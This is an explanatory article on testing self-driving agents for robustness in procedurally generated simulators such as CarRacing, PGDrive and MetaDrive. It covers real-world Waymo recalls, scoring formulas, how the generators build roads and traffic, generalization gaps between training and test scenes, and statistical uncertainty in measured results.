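# Testing the robustness of self-driving agents in procedurally generated driving simulations

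## What robustness means for a self-driving agent, and why it is tested in simulation

A self-driving agent is a program that drives a car by turning observations of the road into steering, throttle and braking commands many times a second. The agent is robust if it keeps driving safely when roads, traffic, weather or sensor readings differ from those in its training, including when someone has chosen the conditions to make it fail. Researchers study robustness mostly in simulators, because the conditions that matter are rare and dangerous on real roads. Many simulators use procedural generation, in which an algorithm lays out the roads and traffic from random parameters, such as how sharply a road bends or how many cars are on it, so nobody has to draw them by hand. A single number, the seed, fixes all the random choices, so anyone who has it can generate the same road again.

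### Failures on real roads in 2026

On 6 November 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a recall query into 2,895 robotaxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). The query checks whether an earlier recall stopped the cars from driving past stopped school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. Waymo had recalled the software in December 2025 and said that every car had the fix by mid-November, but most of the incidents came after that, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which the car stopped briefly and then set off while a student was crossing.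 A query is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo told reporters that it had received no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the original defect. The driving software has a feature that keeps the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature did not cause the defect until an August 2025 release changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus would sometimes compute that it was in the bus's way and set off to clear the road while the bus's lights were still flashing. No collision followed, but Waymo knew of twelve citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025. A test of the new predictions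 alone could easily have missed the defect, because it appeared only when the new predictions, the priority-vehicle feature and a stopped school bus were combined.

It was also rare per mile. When NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025, it estimated that the fleet drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in those seven weeks, or 1.2 million miles per citation. The rate per stopped school bus must have been far higher, since a car does not meet one every mile. A company that tested a new release for 100,000 miles on public roads before launch would quite likely have missed the problem.

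The incidents after the fix need not have the same cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one from 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped.

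Two more recalls in 2026 concerned other kinds of unfamiliar situations. On 20 April an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. Its software detected water that might be impassable but responded wrongly, slowing the car and driving on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo stopped sending cars to faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The other recall covers freeway construction zones. In April, cars in Phoenix failed to recognize ramp closures and drove past the signs into roadworks on six occasions, and on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction, as Waymo told the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

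Yet these robotaxis crash much less often than people do. Waymo's running comparison covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or about 3 crashes where the human rate would give 58. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, studied an older and smaller sample of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts only crashes that a person would typically report to the police and finds a reduction of 68%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% above the human one.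 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that the cars did not use freeways in those years, and that they often drive empty, which lowers the injury count because fewer people are on board.

These crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that didn't end in a crash, such as the twelve cited school-bus events, in which no car hit anybody. They also weight each situation by how often the cars met it. Robustness is about how the agent behaves in each situation, including those that barely affect the crash rate.

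### Ordinary variation, rare situations and chosen conditions

"Robust" covers several demands, and an agent can meet some while failing others. Some notation helps distinguish them. A scenario is one test situation, consisting of a road, a starting position, a goal, and the other road users with their behaviour. Let $p(s)$ be how often scenario $s$ comes up, and let $f(s)$ be 1 if the agent fails in it and 0 otherwise.

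An agent copes with ordinary variation if its average failure rate, $\sum_s p(s)f(s)$, stays low as everyday conditions change, such as when the same left turn comes up at dusk, in fog, or with twice the traffic. Random sampling tests this well, and the crash statistics above roughly measure it.

Coping with rare situations means a low failure rate *within* some unusual set of scenarios $R$, however seldom $R$ comes up. Suppose that one drive in 100,000 meets a flooded fast road, and that the agent fails on half of those drives. That adds only five failures per million drives to the average, which no ordinary test would register, though the agent is hopeless at floods. The tester has to think of floods and measure $P(\text{failure} \mid R)$ directly. (The awkward part is the situations that nobody thought of.)

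When a tester chooses conditions to cause failure, the question is whether the agent fails in *any* scenario in a permitted set $S$, however rare that scenario is, or equivalently whether $\max_{s \in S} f(s) = 1$. For example, a tester might have another car cut in front of the agent, then adjust its speed and the timing of the cut-in until there is a crash. An agent that crashes in one cut-in out of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 random ones without crashing, but a decent search will still find the crash. If $S$ allows the other car to appear one metre ahead at full speed, every agent fails and the test is uninformative, so testers try to restrict $S$ to scenarios that a competent driver could survive.

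### The agent, the ego vehicle and the loop

Researchers call the program under test the driving agent or the policy, and they call the car it controls the ego vehicle. The distinction matters because a test can examine the agent without letting it move the car.

In an open-loop test, the tester feeds the agent the recorded observations from a human drive one by one and compares each action the agent proposes with what the human did, but never carries out the agent's actions. In a closed-loop test, the simulator does carry them out, so each action changes what the agent observes next. For example, an agent might always steer onto a heading one degree off the direction of the lane. In the open-loop test, every frame starts again from the human's position, so the error stays at one degree, which looks excellent. In the closed-loop test, at 10 metres per second, the ego vehicle drifts sideways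 by about 17 centimetres every second, and after ten seconds its centre is on the edge line of a 3.5-metre lane.

Open-loop tests are still popular because they need only recordings. OpenDriveLab, a research group that runs driving competitions, calls the disagreement between open-loop and closed-loop results a central difficulty in testing on real data. Its NAVSIM benchmark is a compromise. It reduces a recorded moment to a simplified view from above and simulates a short stretch of driving from that moment. The second version adds traffic that reacts to the ego vehicle and synthetic images from positions the recording car never occupied.

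How an agent learned to drive affects where it is likely to fail. Imitation learning trains an agent on recordings of an expert, adjusting it until its action for each observation is close to the expert's. Experts seldom leave their lane, so the recordings contain few examples of returning to it, and an agent that drifts a little soon faces observations unlike any in its training. In reinforcement learning, the agent drives by itself and receives a numerical reward, such as points for progress and a deduction for each collision, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more frequent. This gives the agent plenty of practice with its own mistakes, but it must crash many times to learn, which almost rules out training on real roads. It also learns whatever behavior earns reward, including behavior the designer never intended.

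Distribution shift is a difference between training conditions and test conditions. The drifting imitator causes this shift through its own actions, but more often the shift comes from outside, as when a company takes its cars to a new city. Waymo's expansion to 15 US cities has kept putting its cars in situations for which they have no set response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

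In simulation, an agent can be sensor-based or privileged. A sensor-based agent has to find the other cars in data from simulated cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses). A privileged agent reads their true positions from the simulator's memory. No real car could do this, but it helps diagnose failures, because if a privileged agent also fails in a scenario, poor perception cannot be the whole explanation. Competitions forbid privileged agents. CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public contest for driving agents, allows each agent up to eight cameras, two lidars and four radars, and the organizers ban teams that use the simulator's privileged information.

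### Kinds of simulator

In a simulator, a tester can put a stopped school bus on every road without waiting for one to appear or putting children at risk. The tester can also run the old and new releases of the software on the same seeds, which makes it much easier to trace a change in behaviour to the new release. Testing on public roads is slow, and some safety claims would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to support. The drawback of simulation is the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how an agent performs in a simulator and on real roads.

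Simulators differ mainly in where their roads and traffic come from. Procedural simulators generate them by algorithm. CarRacing, a small and widely used example, generates a new closed track for each run and shows it from above, with one car and no traffic. MetaDrive assembles road networks from blocks such as curves, junctions and roundabouts, and adds other vehicles. Other simulators are built by hand, and the best known of these is CARLA. The paper that introduced it, *CARLA* (2017), explains that a team of digital artists made the towns, buildings and vehicles from scratch, and that the user sets the sensors, weather and time of day. Waymax and GPUDrive start from recordings of real traffic. In the simplest mode, log replay, the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the agent does, so if the agent brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind may hit it.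 The newest simulators work with video. Some reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions so the camera can leave its original path, and others use a generative model to produce the next images in response to the agent's actions.

Procedural simulators offer more variety than recorded traffic, but less realism. They can generate a practically endless number of new roads, though only from the parts their programmers included. Recorded traffic contains real human behaviour, but only as much as someone recorded.

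### Success rate and driving score

In any simulator, the tester needs a numerical measure of how well the agent drives. The simplest is the success rate, the share of runs in which the agent completes the task under the benchmark's rules. It is easy to read, but a run that fails ten metres from the goal counts the same as one that fails at the start.

The driving score gives partial credit. For each route it multiplies the percentage of the route that the agent completed, $R$, by a penalty factor $P$ for collisions and rule violations, and the benchmark then averages the result over all routes. In version 2.1 of the CARLA Leaderboard, which took effect in March 2025, the penalty factor is

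$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ is the weight of that type. Hitting a pedestrian has a weight of 1.0, hitting another vehicle 0.70, and hitting a fixed object 0.60. Running a red light and failing to yield to an emergency vehicle each have 0.40, and running a stop sign has 0.25. Say that an agent completes 90% of a route, hits one car and runs one red light. Then $P = 1/(1 + 0.70 + 0.40) = 0.476$, and the driving score is $90 \times 0.476 = 42.9$. Passing a stopped school bus is not on the list at all, so an agent with Waymo's defect would lose nothing for it unless it hit someone.

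The older version multiplied the penalties together. Under CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, a collision with a vehicle cut the score to 0.60 of its value and a red light cut it to 0.70, so the same drive would get $90 \times 0.60 \times 0.70 = 37.8$. The organizers changed the rule because, as the CARLA Leaderboard explains, teams had worked out that an agent could score higher by ending the route early than by driving on. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce. Take an imaginary agent that hits one vehicle in every fifth of the route:

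| Share of route driven before stopping | Score under version 2.0 | Score under version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| 40% | 14.4 | 16.7 |
| 60% | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| 80% | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| 100% | 7.8 | 22.2 |

This agent scores highest under the old rule by stopping after two collisions, but scores more under the new rule if it finishes. Stopping early can still be the better choice under the new rule. For example, an agent with no infractions at 90% of the route keeps 90 points if it stops there, but gets 58.8 if it finishes and hits a car on the way. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, and the organizers advise against comparing them.

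## Building a procedural driving task

An agent's score depends on the roads and traffic it encounters. A procedural simulator generates both, so a tester needs to know how the generator works and what it leaves out.

### A closed track from twelve points

In CarRacing, the agent receives a top-down image of 96 by 96 pixels. According to *Car Racing*, Gymnasium's documentation of the current version, the agent loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1,000/N points for each of the track's N tiles that it reaches, so a full lap in 732 frames earns 1,000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points.

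The track-drawing procedure is short and can be read in full in Tang's *car racing*, a copy of the source code with altered colours and backgrounds. The program divides the circle around the centre into twelve sectors of 30 degrees and puts one checkpoint in each. The first and last checkpoints have fixed angles and lie 225 units from the centre. Each of the other ten has a random angle within its sector and a random distance of 50 to 150 units from the centre, so twenty random numbers determine the whole track.

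Next, the program moves a point counterclockwise around the centre in steps of 3.5 units, and the point's path becomes the middle of the road. At each step the point turns towards the next checkpoint, more sharply the further that checkpoint lies to the side, but never by more than 0.31 radians (about 18 degrees). This cap gives the tightest bend a radius of about 11 units, on a road about 13 units wide. Once the point passes a checkpoint's angle, it heads for the following one, so the road can miss checkpoints. The program traces about five laps and keeps the last complete one. If the two ends of that lap don't meet closely enough, it discards the track and starts again with new random numbers. It doesn't check whether stretches of road overlap.

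AUnicyclingProgrammer, in *[Bug Report] "CarRacing-v3" Appears to Reset before Completing a Lap*, posted Gymnasium 1.0's code, which draws tracks in the same way, and reported a fault in how it counts laps. A lap should be complete once the car has visited 95% of the tiles, but Gymnasium's documentation confirms that the setting for this currently has no effect. A car that cuts a corner and misses one tile has therefore not finished the lap, which matters when measuring success rates.

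*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) replaced the checkpoints with Bézier curves, which are smooth curves shaped by control points. Each track has up to 12 control points. They can be random points within a circle, or a second program can choose them one by one from a 10 × 10 grid, using each cell at most once. The grid keeps the points apart, which limits how much the road overlaps itself.

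There are about $10^{15}$ ways to choose 12 cells out of 100, but none produces any of the Formula One circuits on which the paper tests its agents, because those circuits are too intricate for 12 points. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) explains that Bézier curves can in principle draw any closed track, so the limit comes from the number of points. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still uses 12 points for races between two cars, in which the first car to reach a tile gets twice the reward of the second. Even with an opponent, these tracks have no junctions and never require a car to give way.

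### Road networks from blocks

*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2020) introduced PGDrive, a simulator that assembles road networks from seven types of block: straight roads, curves, ramps for joining or leaving a main road, forks that add or remove lanes, T-junctions, four-way intersections and roundabouts. Each type has its own random parameters. For a straight road, these include the length, the number and width of the lanes, and the lane markings. A curve varies in how sharply it bends, and a roundabout varies in radius. Blocks join at sockets, short straight pieces of road at their ends. A T-junction has three sockets and a roundabout has four.

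The algorithm that joins the blocks is called Block Incremental Generation, and PGDrive's successor, MetaDrive, uses it too. The user sets the number of blocks, $n$, and the maximum number of attempts at each position, $T$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a block type, with equal odds for each, and draw its parameters at random.
2. Pick a random socket on the new block and a random socket on the existing network, and rotate the new block until the two line up.
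3. Check whether any road in the new block crosses any road in the network. If so, discard the block and go back to step 1.
4. If the block fits, add it and move on to the next position, until the map has $n$ blocks.
5. If all $T$ attempts at a position fail, remove the block before it, count that as one failed attempt at the earlier position, and try another block there. If the first position runs out of attempts, start again with an empty map.

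Suppose $n = 3$ and $T = 2$. The algorithm begins with a straight road 80 metres long, which has nothing to collide with. It then draws a hairpin curve, which fits and leads the road back alongside the straight, 40 metres away. For the third position it draws a four-way intersection with arms 50 metres long, but one arm would cross the straight, so the algorithm discards the intersection. The second attempt, a large roundabout, fails for the same reason. The third position has used its two attempts, so the algorithm backtracks and replaces the hairpin with a T-junction, which fits. The third position gets two new attempts, and the first, a gentle curve on the left arm of the junction, fits and completes the map.

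The intersection check also tends to leave finished maps with fewer roundabouts and intersections than the equal odds in step 1 suggest, especially when $n$ is large. These blocks are large, so they collide with the network more often than small ones.

### Traffic and obstacles

Once the roads are in place, PGDrive adds other vehicles at spawn points, which are possible starting positions spread evenly along the lanes. The user sets the traffic density $D$, the number of vehicles per lane per 10 metres. If the roads have a total length of $L$ metres and an average of $X$ lanes, the number of vehicles is

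$$\frac{D \times L \times X}{10}.$$

A density of 0.1 on 600 metres of three-lane road gives $0.1 \times 600 \times 3 / 10 = 18$ vehicles, or one for every 100 metres of lane. The simulator gives each vehicle a random type, target speed and destination, and makes it aggressive or conservative.

Counting the vehicles is more reliable than using the formula, because the link between MetaDrive's density setting and the number of vehicles is not obvious, according to the *Environments* page of its documentation. The page's averages over ten default maps are 8.0 vehicles at density 0.1 and 43.4 at density 0.5, so five times the density gave 5.4 times the vehicles.

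In both simulators, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from traffic research that gives a car's acceleration from its own speed and the gap to the car ahead. In its standard form, the acceleration is

$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT_h + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ the speed at which the gap is closing. The constants are the maximum acceleration $a$, a comfortable braking rate $b$, the minimum gap $s_0$ and the preferred time gap $T_h$. On an empty road the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches its target speed. In traffic, it brakes when the actual gap $s$ is small compared with the desired gap $s^*$.

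Suppose a car has $v_0$ = 30 m/s, $a$ = 1 m/s², $b$ = 2 m/s², $s_0$ = 2 m and $T_h$ = 1.5 s. When it and the car ahead are both travelling at 20 m/s, its desired gap is 2 + 30 = 32 metres. If the car ahead is stationary, the closing speed adds 141 metres to the desired gap. At an actual gap of 100 metres, the formula then gives an acceleration of −2.2 m/s², which is firm but ordinary braking.

The IDM covers only the car's own lane, so the simulators have separate rules for changing lanes and for emergency stops. The simulators also control when traffic starts moving. In respawn mode, vehicles set off at once, and each one that reaches its destination starts again from another spawn point, which keeps the density steady. In trigger mode, the default in MetaDrive, vehicles wait until the ego vehicle comes near; cars at an intersection, for example, set off only when it enters. This produces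 many more encounters per run, but the ego vehicle hardly ever finds an empty junction, so a crash rate from trigger mode is not an estimate of the crash rate in ordinary traffic.

*MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) also scatters traffic cones, crash barriers and broken-down vehicles on the road. More obstacles make the task harder. In these runs, a collision adds to a cost and the agent drives on, so a tester can count several per run.

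### Choices and their costs

A designer has to decide which parameters vary and how widely. An agent can come to depend on anything that stays fixed, and training on many different maps improves its performance on new ones. But a wide range can still produce many similar tests. One MetaDrive environment varies tyre grip from 0.1 to 2.5. According to the documentation, a car with a grip of 0.1 leaves the road on a curve that it can take at 1.2, and raising the grip above 1.2 makes little difference. If the program draws values evenly from the whole range, over half of the runs will have practically the same grip, and few will be slippery.

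Simulating faster means giving up some visual realism. According to Li and colleagues, PGDrive ran up to 500 simulation steps per second on a PC, compared with about 25 for CARLA at the time. They trained one of their agents for up to ten million steps, which would take under six hours at the faster rate and more than four and a half days at the slower one. The comparison favors PGDrive because its figure is for running without rendering images, so an agent that drives by camera would not get that speed. MetaDrive ran at 300 steps per second with ten other vehicles, but its images were less realistic than CARLA's, and its generated scenes had no pedestrians or cyclists.

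Other road users can react to the ego vehicle or follow a script. On roads from real recordings, MetaDrive offers log replay and cars that start from their recorded positions and then follow the IDM. Log replay can cause collisions that are not the agent's fault, whereas reactive cars compensate for the agent's bad driving. For example, if the ego vehicle pulls out at 5 m/s, 15 metres in front of an IDM car doing 20 m/s, the IDM car brakes at the next simulation step, a tenth of a second later, and can just about avoid a crash if its brakes are good. A human driver who takes a second to react would hit the ego vehicle before braking. An agent that trains only among IDM cars may therefore learn to pull out into gaps that are too small.

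The designer also chooses what the agent observes. In the PGDrive experiments, the agent received a list of numbers: 240 distance readings from a simulated lidar, the car's own speed and steering, points along the route, and the positions of the four nearest vehicles. A newer simulator from the research group Emerge Lab gives the agent 1,848 numbers describing its own car, other vehicles and points on the road. Li and colleagues report in the MetaDrive paper that agents learned faster from such numbers than from camera images or a top-down map. However, a test that uses these numbers as input doesn't cover perception.

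A badly chosen observation can also make a task unfair. PGDrive's simulated lidar reached 50 metres, and the car's top speed was 120 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 79 metres to stop, so the agent could not stop in time after detecting a cone in its lane. It would have to swerve, or learn never to drive that fast.

### Describing scenarios instead of drawing them at random

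Random assembly is a poor way to get a particular situation, such as a car pulling out from behind a stopped bus. Testers can instead use a scenario language to specify what must be in the scene and leave only some details to chance. In Scenic, a programming language of this kind, a tester might ask for a parked car 10 to 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, at a slight angle to the kerb. Scenic then generates scenes that match the description.

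OpenSCENARIO, a format from the industry standards body ASAM, has similar features. ASAM's *Parameter distributions* describes how a tester can attach a distribution to a parameter or list the permitted combinations of several parameters. For example, one combination might have the first car start at 50 km/h and the second at 70 km/h. Listing combinations prevents the nonsensical pairings that independent random draws would sometimes produce.

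The drawback is that somebody has to think of each situation. As a compromise for roads, MetaDrive lets the user fix the order of the blocks and leave their dimensions random. The code "SCrRX", for example, always gives a straight road, a curve, an entry ramp, an exit ramp and an intersection.

### Faults in generators

Some generated scenes are impossible to drive. Obstacles may block every lane, or a vehicle may appear so close to the ego vehicle that no driver could avoid it. Emerge Lab reports that in its simulator, an agent that reaches its goal jumps back to its starting position by default, and the simulator then removes the other agents to prevent collisions. Sharp bends are easy to check. On a flat road with friction coefficient $\mu$, a car at speed $v$ cannot hold a bend with a radius below $v^2/(g\mu)$, where $g$ is 9.8 m/s². At 20 m/s and $\mu = 0.7$, this is 58 metres. A tighter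 bend is still drivable if the car has room to slow down first.

To find other impossible scenes, the tester can run every seed with a reference driver, ideally a privileged agent with a generous time limit. Any scene the driver completes is possible. If it fails, a person has to check whether the scene is impossible or just too hard for that driver.

A scene may also be drivable in the physics but misleading in the picture. TORCS's *Track Manual* explains that the racing simulator stores each track as both a physical description and a visual model. A careless edit to the visual model can shift the visible edge of the road away from the physical edge. A privileged agent would not reveal this fault, because it doesn't use the picture. The tester can find it by driving a car along the visible edge and recording where the physical road ends.

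Near-duplicates are harder to notice, because each seed seems to give a different scene. MetaDrive's *Build New Env* tutorial picks one of three maps from the remainder when the seed is divided by three, so any number of seeds gives only three maps. Repetition is less obvious in maps built from blocks. Seven block types allow only $7^3 = 343$ sequences of three blocks, so many of 1,000 such maps must share a sequence and differ only in their dimensions and in which sockets the blocks use. In *Probabilistic Generative Modeling for Procedural Roundabout Generation for Developing Countries*, Ikram, Pan and Liu (2023) complain more broadly that rule-based road generators lack diversity.

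Duplicates do most harm when one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set. MetaDrive's documentation shows that maps with the same seed but different numbers of blocks are often alike, and the smaller map can be part of the larger one. A tester who trains an agent on three-block maps and tests it on five-block maps from the same seeds is therefore partly testing it on familiar roads. To detect this overlap, the tester can write each map as its sequence of blocks with rounded dimensions, count the distinct maps, and find the most similar training map for each test map.

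Some road types never appear. The PGDrive paper lists the fork among its seven blocks, but PGDrive's *Environment Configuration* marks it as unfinished. MetaDrive's documentation also marks the fork as unfinished, though MetaDrive has separate merge and split blocks. Counting the blocks in a sample of maps would reveal a missing type. If a type has a one-in-seven chance at each position, its absence from 100 three-block maps can't be luck.

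Other gaps come from the generation algorithm, and counting blocks won't reveal them. Block Incremental Generation attaches each new block at one socket and rejects any block that crosses the existing network, so two branches can never meet again. Its maps therefore have no overpasses and, apart from roundabouts, no loops, such as a city block that a car could drive around. In CarRacing, the car always starts counterclockwise, so every lap has 360 degrees more left turning than right. This left-turn bias is easy to test for and to remove, because the mirror image of any CarRacing track is also a valid track. To find gaps like these, the tester has to list the features of the roads on which the agent will eventually drive and search the generated maps for each one.

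## Testing on roads and traffic the agent has not seen

An agent that does well on its training roads may have learned only those roads rather than how to drive. The tester checks this by running the agent on new roads from the same generator.

The tester reserves two separate ranges of seeds and trains the agent on scenes from only one of them. After training, the tester measures how often the agent succeeds, crashes and leaves the road in each range. The generalization gap is the success rate on the training scenes minus the success rate on the test scenes. An example in MetaDrive's documentation uses 1,000 training scenes starting at seed 1000 and 200 test scenes starting at seed 0. Both sets use the same other settings, so only the random draws differ. The test success rate matters as well as the gap, because an agent that drives poorly in both sets, succeeding in only 40% of scenes in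 each, has a gap of zero.

### Success rate instead of reward

Reward is a poor way to compare performance on training and test roads, because it depends on road length. In PGDrive, the agent gets about one point per metre of progress and 20 for arriving, and loses 10 for a crash and 5 for leaving the road. The reward also includes small terms for speed and smooth steering. An agent that completes a 200-metre route gets about 220 points, while one that crashes 400 metres into a 600-metre route gets about 390. If the test roads were longer than the training roads, the average reward could go up even if the agent crashed more often.

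The success rate counts every scene once, which is why Li and colleagues preferred it for PGDrive. Road length still affects it somewhat, because a longer road gives the agent more chances to crash. But if the seeds are random and both sets of scenes are large, the sets will have similar mixtures of road lengths.

### Results on generated roads

For the main PGDrive experiment, Li and colleagues made seven training sets, ranging from one scene to 1,000. They trained separate agents on each set and ran them all on the same test set. They used two reinforcement learning algorithms: PPO (proximal policy optimization), which learns only from the agent's latest driving, and SAC (soft actor-critic), which also stores earlier driving and learns from it again. They repeated every experiment five times.

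Agents trained on a single map did far better on that map than on the test set. As the number of training scenes grew, the test success rate rose, and agents crashed and left the road less often. With the larger training sets, test performance could match training performance. SAC generalized better than PPO while using a tenth as many training steps. Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran the experiment in MetaDrive.

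The gap between performance on training scenes and on new roads narrowed partly because performance on the training scenes fell as their number grew, as we would expect if agents trained on few scenes were partly memorizing them. Performance on new roads therefore improved by less than the gap narrowed.

Varying the traffic density during training, like adding more scenes, helps an agent generalize. Li and colleagues trained one PGDrive agent at a fixed density of 0.1 and another at densities that varied between 0 and 0.4. The second agent consistently did better, even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had seen in training. Agents trained with a tyre friction coefficient of 0.6 also generalized better than agents trained with 1.0, probably because a slippery car forces the agent to brake early and steer gently, and these habits still work when the grip is good.

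Another experiment compared an agent trained on 300 maps of one block each with an agent trained on 100 maps of three blocks each. Both had 300 blocks to learn from and mastered their own training maps, but the three-block agent did better on new three-block maps. Practicing roundabouts and curves separately was apparently not enough to teach an agent to drive from one into the other. The comparison somewhat favors the three-block agent, though, because only its training maps resembled the test maps.

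Safety can overfit as well. Li and colleagues tested this in PGDrive scenes with obstacles, where each crash adds 1 to a cost and the run goes on. They trained agents in two ways. Reward shaping simply subtracts a penalty from the reward for each crash. The Lagrangian method has the agent maximize

$$R - \lambda(C - d),$$

where $R$ is the total reward for a run, $C$ is the total cost, and $d$ is the permitted cost, here 3. Training raises the weight $\lambda$ while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below.

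With few training scenes, agents trained by either method crashed rarely on the training roads but often on the test roads. The Lagrangian method led to about half as many test crashes as reward shaping, and training on more scenes reduced them under both methods. An agent that stays within a crash limit throughout training can therefore still exceed it on new roads.

### Larger training sets

Recent experiments have extended these curves to many more scenes, though with road layouts and starting positions from Waymo's recordings instead of generated maps. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained agents on 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 scenes, with the same policy driving all the cars. They found no significant gap between training and test scenes when they trained on 10,000 scenes or more. On average, 99.84% of the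 cars in a training scene reached their goals and 0.38% collided, compared with 99.81% and 0.44% in 10,000 test scenes.

These percentages overstate how well the cars drive, because they include cars that start right next to their goals and only have to stay put, and because they are calculated per car, not per scene. About 9% of the test scenes contained at least one car that crashed, left the road or failed to arrive. Roundabouts, which are rare in the recordings, were overrepresented among the worst cases.

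Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a harder test. From 10,000 held-out scenes they picked the 200 in which the recorded path of the ego vehicle crossed the most paths of other road users, and they ran each agent ten times in each, with the other road users in log replay. A crash counted as the agent's fault if the agent was moving towards a vehicle in front of it. The results for agents that trained without any human driving data were:

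| Training scenes | Success rate | Crash rate | At-fault crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.2% | 50.1% | 46.2% |
| 100 | 59.8% | 34.3% | 29.9% |
| 1,000 | 86.8% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| 10,000 | 89.1% | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| 50,000 | 90.8% | 8.7% | 4.9% |

Most of the improvement comes in the first thousand scenes. The changes between 10,000 and 50,000 scenes are small enough to be due to chance, and the at-fault rate rises slightly. More scenes can nearly close the gap on ordinary traffic, but an agent trained on 50,000 scenes still fails in about one in eleven of these crowded scenes. One likely reason, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, is that difficult encounters are rare in the training recordings, so the agent gets little practice at them.

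CARLA has far fewer ready-made routes. *CaRL* (2025) describes a script that generates extra training routes and tries to place a random traffic situation about every 100 metres. The stated reason is that repeating the few existing routes would probably lead to overfitting, though this was expected rather than measured.

### The uncertainty of a measured gap

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 188 of 200 training scenes and 150 of 200 test scenes. Its success rates are 94% and 75%, so the gap is 19 percentage points. With other random scenes the numbers would have come out a little differently. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

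$$0.19 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{200} + \frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{200}} = 0.19 \pm 0.068,$$

or about 12 to 26 points. The agent almost certainly has a gap, but the test can't tell a moderate one from a large one. To halve the width of the interval, the tester needs four times as many scenes.

The formula assumes that the scenes are independent. Ten runs of the same scene are not independent, because an agent that fails once at a difficult junction will probably fail there again. Cornelisse and colleagues give margins for the 200 crowded scenes that are about as wide as the formula would give for 2,000 independent scenes, so they are probably too narrow.

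The interval also describes only one trained agent. Training starts from random network weights and includes random actions, so a second agent from the same procedure may turn out quite different. Suppose a tester trains five agents and finds gaps of 11, 15, 19, 24 and 26 points. The average is again 19, with a standard deviation of 6.2. With only five agents, the 95% interval for the procedure's average gap is $19 \pm 2.78 \times 6.2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 11 to 27 points. Adding test scenes would make each agent's gap more precise, but the tester would need to train more agents to learn how much they vary.

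This variation can be very large. In MetaDrive's obstacle scenes, Li and colleagues trained each type of agent five times. SAC with reward shaping had an average success rate of 80%, give or take 4 points. Constrained policy optimization, an algorithm designed to keep penalties within a limit, averaged 21%, give or take 29 points, so at least one of its agents must have done far better than the others. A tester who trained only one agent could have badly misjudged that algorithm. The 2026 results in the table above have this weakness, since the training settings list a single random seed.

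### Test scenes that are not new

Different training and test seeds can still produce the same scenes. In *Seeing Before Colliding*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) compared a standard safe-training method with their own, which uses an image-recognition model to spot danger before a crash. They set aside seeds 10000 to 10019 for tests in MetaDrive. They report that MetaDrive picks a scene by dividing the seed by the number of scenes, 100 by default, and taking the remainder. The test seeds therefore produced scenes 0 to 19, all of which were in the training set. About 40% of these test runs had a crash cost of more than four times the limit, whichever method the agent had trained with. After they raised the number of scenes to 10,000, the rates at medium difficulty were 41% for the standard method and 26% for theirs.

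However, the repair shouldn't have worked according to their own formula. Dividing 10000 by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still lead to scenes 0 to 19. The repair may have helped anyway, because a million training steps, at several hundred steps per run, make only a few thousand runs, so many of the 10,000 scenes would go unvisited. The new setting may also have made training more varied, which would have changed the agents as well as the test.

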